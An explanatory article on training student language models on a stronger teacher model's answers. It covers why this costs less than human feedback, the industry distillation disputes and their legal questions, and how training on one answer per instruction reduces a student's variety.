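# Training language models on a stronger model's answers: why it is cheap, and what one answer per instruction leaves out

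## What does it mean to train one language model on another's answers?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. To train one model on another's answers, researchers collect a strong model's replies to instructions, then adjust a weaker model until it tends to write similar replies. They call the strong model the teacher, the weaker one the student, and the procedure distillation, or sometimes imitation. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation from the most advanced models as the main way to produce small models that are both capable and practical to run.

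### What a base model does with a question

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model. It can continue almost any passage fluently, but an answer is only one of the things that can follow a question on a web page. The line "Give three tips for staying healthy" might come from a school worksheet, where the next line is probably another exercise, or it might be the headline of a magazine column, followed by a byline. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the same instruction in *Tuna* to illustrate that a base model may continue it in good English and still be of no use to the person who typed it.

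Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continued the request as if it were text from a random web page. *The Turking Test* (2020) had already documented such failures. The study gave a language model the written instructions for crowd-work tasks, and the model sometimes produced more instructions instead of following the ones it was given. When asked to write questions about a news story, it sometimes just added more highlights to the story's summary.

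Newer base models also write differently from their fine-tuned counterparts. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The base versions' longer outputs tended to be more predictable and repetitive per token than their shorter ones, and fine-tuning mostly reversed this tendency.

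The base model can have the knowledge to answer an instruction and still not reliably carry it out. Tips for staying healthy must appear thousands of times in its training text. A user can often get the model to produce three of them by first typing a few questions with their answers, so that another answer becomes the most likely continuation.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The most direct way to instil that tendency is to show the model examples of good answers. People write answers to a range of instructions, and developers continue the training on these examples, adjusting the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities) to make the example answers more likely. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or more specifically instruction tuning when each example pairs an instruction with an answer. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024)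 explains that formatting tokens mark where the instruction ends and the answer begins. The training normally counts only the answer's tokens, since the aim is to improve the model's answers rather than its ability to write users' questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further and uses people's judgements as well as their writing. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is the standard example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

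1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes an instruction and an answer and outputs a score predicting how much people would like the answer.
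3. The fine-tuned model then wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the weights towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1 limited the risk of chasing high scores that no person would have given.

The contractors preferred the results by a wide margin. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Supervised fine-tuning produced part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added more. The contractors' judgements are noisy, since two contractors comparing the same answers agreed about 73% of the time. They also come from particular people, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome as alignment with the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, without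 claiming to have captured human values at large.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into the original training. The preference figures fit this view. At 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Those examples closed some of the gap without any change to the weights. If the base model already has the abilities and mainly has to learn to answer, it may not need many training examples.

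### A stronger model as the source of examples

The example answers can come from a model that already answers well. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a program wrote the examples, so a developer can send the instructions to a teacher model and store its answers. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) did this in *Alpaca*, with an OpenAI model as the teacher and Meta's LLaMA 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, as the student.

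For example, the developer sends the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy" to the teacher through its API, the interface that programs use to query a model over the internet. Suppose the teacher replies, "Walk for half an hour a day, eat vegetables with every meal, and keep a regular bedtime." The developer saves the instruction and the reply as one record in a file. The teacher contributes nothing more, so training can proceed even if it goes offline.

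Next, the training program gives the student the instruction from the record and looks up the probability that the student assigns to "Walk" as the first word of the answer. An untrained student might give it 1% (an invented figure) and put much of the rest on continuations such as a second instruction. The program computes how to change each weight to make "Walk" slightly more likely. Then it does the same for "for" after "Walk", for "half" after "Walk for", and so on to the full stop, always using the teacher's words as the preceding text. In practice, it processes all these positions at once, along with many other records, and then changes all the weights by a small step.

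Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "Walk" lowers the total probability of all other openings by the same amount. The second instruction becomes less likely, as it should, but so do "Sleep", "Drink" and "Exercise", any of which could have opened an equally good answer.

Training on one record changes the student very little, but the changes shared by thousands of records with different instructions add up. In nearly every record, an answer follows the instruction, in complete sentences and in the teacher's usual format, so the student learns to answer that way even when an instruction was never in the file. Afterwards it will probably respond to the health question with three tips, though not necessarily the ones in the record or especially good ones. Li and colleagues expect such a student to offer three general tips where people might have liked more detailed ones. The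 sample answers to this instruction in *TeaMs-RL* (2024), a paper on generating instruction data, differ in much the same way. One recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week and seven to nine hours of sleep a night, while others give general advice about a balanced diet and enough rest. All of them follow the instruction, but a file with one answer per instruction includes only the one the teacher happened to write.

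### Full probabilities or text alone

The term distillation predates chatbots, and it originally referred to training on more information than an answer alone provides. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) dealt with networks that sort inputs, such as images, into classes. Such a network assigns a probability to every class, and Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities it gives to wrong classes contain much of what it has learned. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The label "BMW" leaves this information out. They therefore trained a small network to reproduce all of a large network's probabilities, which they called soft targets, after mathematically flattening the distribution so that the small values carried more weight.

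On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network that learned from the correct labels made 146. When the same small network also had to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. (The comparison flatters the method somewhat. The small network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting, and some other form of protection would presumably have helped it too.)

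In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits, which indicate, among other things, which 2s look a little like a 3.

A language model produces the same kind of information at every step of an answer. Before the teacher wrote "Walk", it computed a probability for each token in its vocabulary, perhaps 30% for "Walk", 25% for "Eat", 20% for "Sleep" and smaller probabilities for the rest. A student that trains on these probabilities learns in a single step that there are several good ways to begin and roughly how highly the teacher rates each, which it couldn't learn from the word "Walk" alone.

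Sequence-level distillation, a term from a 2016 paper by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, means training on a teacher's whole texts without the probabilities behind them. Li and colleagues point out that instruction tuning on a teacher's answers is essentially a form of it. Researchers also call distillation "white-box" when the teacher's probabilities are available and "black-box" when only its text is.

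With commercial teachers, the developer seldom has the choice. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reserve the term "model imitation" for this situation, in which the API does not reveal the teacher's training data, architecture or next-token probabilities. Some APIs used to return more of these probabilities than they do now. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tabulates what the leading closed models return, up to those of March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for up to 20 top candidates for each token. GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, depending on the configuration. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned up to 20, but Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never offered it for any Claude model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use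 Agents* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's reasoning models, Gemini 3 and Claude return no token probabilities.

Some teachers' probabilities are available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that all of xAI's available models returned the probabilities of their top candidates, and anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher, such as a Qwen or Llama model, can compute every probability. But probability-based methods compare teacher and student token by token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that this requires a shared vocabulary, and models from different families often split text into tokens differently. Any student can train on any teacher's plain text, however, which helps explain why fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers remains, according to Chen and colleagues, the standard method when the teacher is closed.

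In the common setup, the student trains on a file of instructions, each paired with one answer from the teacher, and learns to make those answers more likely. Why does this cost so much less than the contractors, rankings and reward model behind InstructGPT? What does the student fail to learn from only one answer per instruction, and can ranked answers, additional answers or the teacher's comments on the student's own attempts make up for it? Does the student pick up only the teacher's style, or can it match or even exceed the teacher's ability?

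## Why is it so much cheaper than collecting human feedback?

Writing and ranking answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did, is slow. A developer with access to a teacher model can collect tens of thousands of answers for the price of the API calls. The Stanford group behind Alpaca spent less than $600 on data and training combined. That figure excludes the far larger sums that Meta had already spent on the base model and OpenAI on the teacher.

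### Having a model write the instructions

Someone has to supply the instructions that the teacher answers, and writing tens of thousands of varied ones is a lot of work for people. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write nearly all of them. The researchers and their labmates wrote only 175 tasks, each with one worked example, and put them into a pool.

In each round, the prompt listed eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had written earlier. They appeared as tasks 1 to 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and the prompt ended with "Task 9:". A base model is a poor assistant because it tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it, but here that tendency led GPT-3 to continue the list with new instructions.

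GPT-3 then wrote examples for each new task. For most tasks, it wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the output. This order worked badly for classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 identify which instructions were classification tasks. For those, it wrote a label first and then an input to fit it.

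Finally, simple rules filtered the results. A new instruction entered the pool only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already there (a score below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order). The rules also removed instructions mentioning images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, outputs that merely repeated the input, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. Removing those last examples is a sensible precaution against contradictions, but it also removes any sign that a request can have several good answers.

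The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable.

Fine-tuning on this flawed file still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100 on 119 benchmark tasks outside the training data. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had started so low largely because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Much of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer and then end it, which a model can learn even from wrong answers in the right format.

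So far the teacher and the student were the same model, but Wang and colleagues also tried a stronger teacher. They kept the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, rewrite the outputs. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the rewritten outputs. More instructions of the original quality would have helped much less, since the ratings almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions.

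Generating the whole dataset cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it through OpenAI's API cost another $338. OpenAI then charged $20 per million tokens, so $600 paid for about 30 million tokens. The finished outputs average 19 words and total only about 1.6 million words, so most of the money must have gone on the long prompts, which repeated many worked examples for every new task, and on text that the filters threw away.

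### Alpaca and Vicuna

Alpaca's developers at Stanford started from the same 175 seed tasks and cut this overhead. According to the project's README, they used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers, generated 20 instructions at a time, and dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks. They also generated only one example per instruction, where the earlier procedure had produced two or three, so the single answer per instruction was partly a way to save money.

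Generating the 52,000 instructions with answers cost less than $500, or under one cent per pair. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which Taori and colleagues estimated would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers. Five of the developers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and text-davinci-003's in 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the test, which used requests such as writing emails and social media posts, was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. Still, a near tie on everyday requests was remarkable for less than $600 of data generation and fine-tuning, and it surprised them too.

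A few weeks later, another academic team avoided even the cost of API calls by using answers ChatGPT had already given to users. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. The team used 70,000 of them, according to The Decoder's *Vicuna*. Training cost about $300. People presumably share the conversations they find impressive or amusing, so the team may also have gotten a little human selection for free. With GPT-4 as the judge, LMSYS put Vicuna's quality at over 90% of ChatGPT's, in an evaluation it called "fun and non-scientific".

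### What the human work would have cost

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to study methods like RLHF without paying people for every experiment, so in *AlpacaFarm* they prompted GPT-4 and other OpenAI models to pick the better of two answers. A thousand of these simulated judgements cost $6, about 50 times less than crowdworkers charged, which puts the human price at roughly $300 per thousand. Their experiments with real people used 10,000 comparisons, which at those rates would cost about $3,000 from crowdworkers and $60 from the models.

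GPT-4's cheap judgements agreed with the human annotators' choices 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). However, GPT-4 on its own was too consistent, and training on its choices had different effects from training on people's. Dubois and colleagues therefore combined 13 simulated annotators with different prompts and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. Their ranking of eleven methods in this simulation closely matched the ranking they got with human feedback (a correlation of 0.98).

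InstructGPT needed far more than 10,000 comparisons. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings for its 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. At 30 cents each, these would cost between $60,000 and $360,000. This estimate is rough because ranking several answers together takes less time than judging every pair separately, while OpenAI's contractors probably cost more than ordinary crowdworkers. Ouyang and colleagues screened them with a test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

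None of this includes the demonstrations, which the contractors had to write from scratch. Comparing two answers only requires reading them and choosing one. Ouyang and colleagues also generally told the contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. An API charges the same per token for an answer about tax law as for one about healthy eating, but the tax answer may be wrong, and a developer who wants to check it has to pay an expert.

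The developer pays less partly because a file with one answer per instruction contains less information. Unlike a ranking, it doesn't show which answers people like less.

### The bills that remain

Ouyang and colleagues also reported how much computation each stage took, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, more than 700 times as much as fine-tuning on demonstrations.

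Distillation doesn't remove the largest of these costs, which is pretraining. Training Alpaca cost under $100 because Meta had already paid to pretrain LLaMA and had made it available to researchers. A developer without a suitable base model must pretrain one or find someone who will share one.

The price of a teacher's answers doesn't reflect the full cost of building the teacher. According to Dubois and colleagues, text-davinci-003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruct series trained by reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT. So human feedback did contribute to Alpaca, indirectly. OpenAI had paid for the labels and the training, and then sold the model's answers at $20 per million tokens. Taori and colleagues bought those answers, which can be very cheap even when the model was expensive to train.

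Besides labelling, the student's developer saves on exploration. In reinforcement learning, a model has to try many answers to find which score well, and most attempts are worth little in themselves. A student that trains on a teacher's answers starts from the results of a search that the teacher's developer has already paid for. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, a former Alibaba engineer explains that after one expensive query to an American model, a Chinese team can keep the solution to a difficult problem and reuse it repeatedly to train its own system.

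The cost of the answers depends mainly on their length. Suppose a leading teacher model costs $50 per million output tokens. A dataset the size of Alpaca's, with 52,000 answers of 500 tokens each, contains 26 million output tokens and costs $1,300, not counting the much shorter instructions. Training a student to reason requires reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before a final answer, which can easily run to 10,000 tokens on hard problems. A collection of 1.2 million such traces contains 12 billion tokens and costs $600,000, more than 460 times as much, because it has 23 times as many records and each is 20 times as long.

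$600,000 is too expensive for a university group but a modest expense for a company that trains its own base models, especially if the alternative is to have the student discover the same solutions by trial and error. Training also takes more computation, since the student has to process all 12 billion tokens, possibly several times. Anthropic similarly says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that using a teacher's output in large campaigns requires advanced chips.

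### How widely developers do it

Leading laboratories regularly distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to the same Anthropic post. In that case the developer owns the teacher, can use all of the teacher's probabilities and needs nobody's permission. Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and, as Caixin Global reported, highlighted its use of distillation throughout training.

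Developers also train on the outputs of competitors' models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) recounts Elon Musk's testimony in the lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

The best public evidence on Chinese practice comes from the Reuters review behind the Straits Times story of November 2026. It covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. Some projects were small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750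 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Others were more systematic. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described how they generated material in other languages with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. Chinese companies now sell or use software that automates such steps, and they employ specialists to prepare the data.

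Some organisations train on a stronger model's answers for reasons other than cost. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026) includes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents from military and security-linked institutions. One army unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries, because it considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and wanted one that could run entirely inside its own network.

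The largest numbers come from Anthropic, which can observe the requests that reach its Claude models. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories, in violation of its terms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic published figures for five companies, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The periods differ so much that daily averages are more informative than the totals:

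| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

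(The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that Anthropic counted over three full months.)

These attributions come from one company, which competes with the firms it names. Not every exchange is a training example, either. Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up outputs it had already collected, and Alibaba also used it to help engineer new models. Still, 190 million exchanges is more than 3,000 times the number of answers in Alpaca's file. Even at only 1,000 output tokens per exchange, they would total 190 billion tokens and cost $9.5 million at the price assumed above.

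Sokhansanj argued in July that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were so few for such strong models that they might have been ordinary industry practice, and that distillation might have contributed little to DeepSeek's success. The new figures also weaken this argument, because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of that month. It is still unclear how much the exchanges improved DeepSeek's models.

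In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has made their development much faster and cheaper. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

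Chinese officials reject the accusation. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they defended distillation at a July meeting in Chengdu as a standard technique in AI development, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that, after the advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Moonshot denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

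The two sides disagree less about the technique itself than this exchange suggests. The US agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, but object to how these companies obtained the answers and at what scale. Some American companies worry that this distinction will get lost. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. It urged policymakers to use targeted measures against unlawful extraction and leave ordinary distillation alone.

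### Terms of service and the law

The clearest restriction is contractual. When Taori and colleagues released Alpaca in 2023, they allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Their other reasons were LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. OpenAI's terms still restrict this use of model output, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission for it.

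A breach of contract is not necessarily theft, and Sokhansanj argues that American intellectual property law fits distillation poorly. Copyright could cover a model's code, but a distiller never copies it, and text that a model produces without enough human authorship isn't protected. Patents don't help either, because training on a model's answers does not by itself reproduce a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers.

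Sokhansanj allowed that the case would be different if distillers obtained something the developer keeps hidden, such as a model's full private reasoning, but in July there was no evidence that they had. Two months later, Anthropic reported that several laboratories had done this with Claude. If a court accepted the evidence, a trade secret claim would be considerably stronger than for the kind of copying that produced Alpaca.

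The US law against computer fraud might also apply. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, violating a website's terms has generally not been enough for liability, but getting around a block on access might be. Even then, only the manner of access would be unlawful under this law, not the training itself. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on, and that US companies had therefore chosen to lobby their government instead of suing.

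## What can a student not learn from a single answer?

What a student can learn from a dataset with one answer per instruction depends on the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### The fine-tuning loss

Call the instruction x and the teacher's answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The student gives each token a probability p that depends on the instruction and on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which is a sum over the tokens:

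loss = −log p(y | x) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A token adds 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the student gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.1 if the student gives it 90%.

Now suppose the developer could collect every answer the teacher might give to x and weight each by the teacher's probability for it, q(y | x). The average loss over all these answers splits into two sums:

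average loss = Σ q(y | x) × (−log p(y | x))

= Σ q(y | x) × log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) + Σ q(y | x) × (−log q(y | x))

The first sum is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the student is from the teacher, and it is zero only if both give every answer the same probability. The second sum is the teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out the teacher's answers are. The student doesn't affect the entropy, so lowering the average loss is the same as lowering the forward KL. A student that reached the minimum would give A, B or any other answer exactly as often as the teacher does. With enough text to train on, it could get there without the teacher's probabilities.

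The forward KL also encourages variety, because it grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher sometimes writes approaches zero. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that after training to convergence, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus whatever KL remains. A student too weak to match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher. So if students become repetitive after fine-tuning, the cause is more likely to be the sample of answers than the forward KL.

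### One draw from three answers

Suppose the teacher has three possible answers to an instruction. It gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and people would like C best. A student with access to the full distribution would learn the same three probabilities, and its average loss would be 1.03, the teacher's entropy.

The developer asks once and gets A, so the training target for this instruction gives A probability 1 and every other answer probability 0. The loss on this record falls to zero only if the student always answers A. Its forward KL from the teacher's real distribution is then infinite, because it never gives B or C. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes the same thing for each token, where the standard loss is the forward KL to a target that puts all its probability on the one token in the file. Zucchet and Linderman's result implies that the student's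 entropy on its training data equals its training loss, so a student that memorises the file perfectly has no variety left in its answers to those instructions.

One draw misses C 80% of the time. Four independent draws all miss it 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power), and sixteen all miss it 3% of the time. If the developer instead asks for the teacher's most probable answer, they get A every time.

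A record that contains only A doesn't show that the teacher also gives B and C, or that it gives B more often than C. More draws would show both, since the answers' frequencies would approach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they wouldn't show that C is the best answer. A student with unlimited draws learns to copy the teacher perfectly, so it gives the best answer one time in five, as the teacher does. Li and colleagues see this lack of knowledge about better answers as the central weakness of single-response data.

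The file also contains no answers labeled as bad. Training on A lowers the probability of a bad answer D, but only because it lowers the probability of every answer except A. If the student initially assigns C and D the same probability, the loss lowers both equally.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through the arithmetic for a single token. Suppose the student gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher's token is the third. One training step raises the third token's logit (the raw score from which the model computes a probability) by 0.8 times the learning rate, and lowers the other three by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 times the learning rate. Each alternative's logit drops in proportion to its probability, so the most plausible alternatives lose the most. The loss sets no point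 at which this stops, so further training keeps lowering the alternatives, by smaller and smaller amounts, until they have no probability left.

### Why many instructions soften the problem

A student learns from similar instructions together, so it can recover the teacher's mixture of answers even when each instruction has only one. Suppose the file contains 1,000 requests for health advice in slightly different words, and the teacher answered each one once. About 500 of the answers will resemble A, 300 will resemble B and 200 will resemble C. If the student treats the requests alike, it minimizes its average loss by giving the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Giving A a probability of 1 would make its loss infinite on the first B.

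An answer drawn at random is a fair sample of the teacher's distribution. On a first pass through the data, the average update from single answers equals the update from the full distribution, and with many records the noise largely cancels. This breaks down when the student goes over the same file several times and begins to remember which answer belonged to which instruction. Unusual instructions are also a problem because the file has few similar ones to average over. If the developer always took the teacher's most probable answer, the student can't learn the teacher's mix of answers from the file.

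*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. For the teacher above, it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Suppose many students each memorise one fresh draw from this teacher, so that half always answer A, 30% always answer B and 20% always answer C. Averaged over all the students, the distribution is exactly the teacher's, but every student has a collision probability of 1. In the paper's decomposition, the excess of 0.62 is entirely due to sampling noise, which always increases repetition. Systematic errors, such as habits left over from the base model, can increase or reduce it, so a fine-tuned model can also be more varied than its target.

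They also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL. At a KL of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. So a student with a small forward KL from its target can't be much more repetitive than the target.

Their experiments with four small language models fit the theory. Before fine-tuning on three large social surveys, three of the models typically repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as much as the people surveyed. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level of repetition. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level. These results are good evidence against the idea that supervised fine-tuning always narrows a model's output, but weaker evidence about data with one response per instruction, because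 surveys and programming sites contain many people's answers to the same question.

### Kim and Rush's shortcut

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, deliberately chose a single answer for each source sentence. They wanted to shrink translation models, and argued that a student should match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences as well as for the next word. But computing the whole-sentence loss exactly requires summing over every possible translation, and the number of these grows exponentially with length. They therefore replaced the distribution with its most probable sentence. Even that is too hard to find exactly, so they approximated it with beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few of the best-scoring partial translations at each step.

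Kim and Rush admitted that using one sentence to represent the teacher's whole distribution "seems like a poor approximation", but because beam search worked so well for translation, they believed that one sentence held a large share of the probability. They measured that share at 1.3% for their English–German teacher and 2.3% for their Thai–English one. Those shares are large for one sentence among so many possible translations, but they still leave out about 98% of the probability.

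The shortcut still improved the larger English–German student, which had 84 million parameters to the teacher's 221 million. Training on the teacher's sentences raised its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 14.7 to 18.9 when the student picked the most probable word at each step. Training on the teacher's full next-word probabilities raised it only to 15.4, even though they contain far more information.

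Kim and Rush's explanation was that a small student does better if it uses its parameters to model only the region around the teacher's top translation. Consistent with this, the probability the student gave its own top translation rose from 0.9% to 16.9%. But it became much worse at predicting human translations. Its perplexity on them, roughly the number of words it was choosing between at each step, rose from 8.2 to 22.7.

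They mentioned two ways to keep more of the distribution, by training on several of the best sentences from the beam or by drawing sentences at random. The five best would have covered only 2.8% of the English–German teacher's probability, and they found the single sentence good enough. Others then adopted single-sentence training for translation models that write all the words of a sentence at once. Such models have trouble when the data mix several valid translations. *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) explains that training on the teacher's output became their default because that output is simpler and more deterministic than human text, but the paper still argues for more than one reference per sentence.

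Today, a setting called temperature controls the choice between a random draw and the top answer. A low temperature concentrates the teacher's probabilities on its most likely choices before each draw. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) points out that Kim and Rush's shortcut is the limit of ordinary distillation as the temperature approaches zero. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a higher temperature made teachers' solutions to mathematics problems more diverse but also a worse match for the student.

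Training a student on only one answer probably matters less in translation than in following instructions. Two good translations of a sentence mean the same thing, so the student needs to learn only one. But good answers to "Give three tips for staying healthy" may have no tips in common, so a student trained on one answer may miss all the advice in another.

### How much variety students lose in practice

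*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) provides the most direct test on single-response data. It fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on the Alpaca dataset and had each model answer the same prompts several times. It then measured the overlap between the answers with Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the answers share more words and phrases. On a set of short open-ended prompts, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's Self-BLEU score from 12.2 to 44.5, and the other five models also became more repetitive. The answers also improved, with Llama's quality score, as judged by a language model, rising from 3.5 to 4.2 out of 5.

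On short stories, overlap roughly doubled for most of the models. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, which had already been trained further after pretraining and still tended to reason step by step before telling a story.

Some of the lost variety had no value, since a base model that continues into a second worksheet question produces very diverse text. Li, Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the base Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples so that it would answer. Its diversity (100 minus Self-BLEU) was then 73.6, compared with 71.1 for the fine-tuned version. A second measure, based on differences in meaning, fell from 14.2 to 13.9. They call the reduction significant, but on these figures it is small. The examples may also have made the base model's answers more uniform, so the true loss is probably between this result and the much larger one on Alpaca's file.

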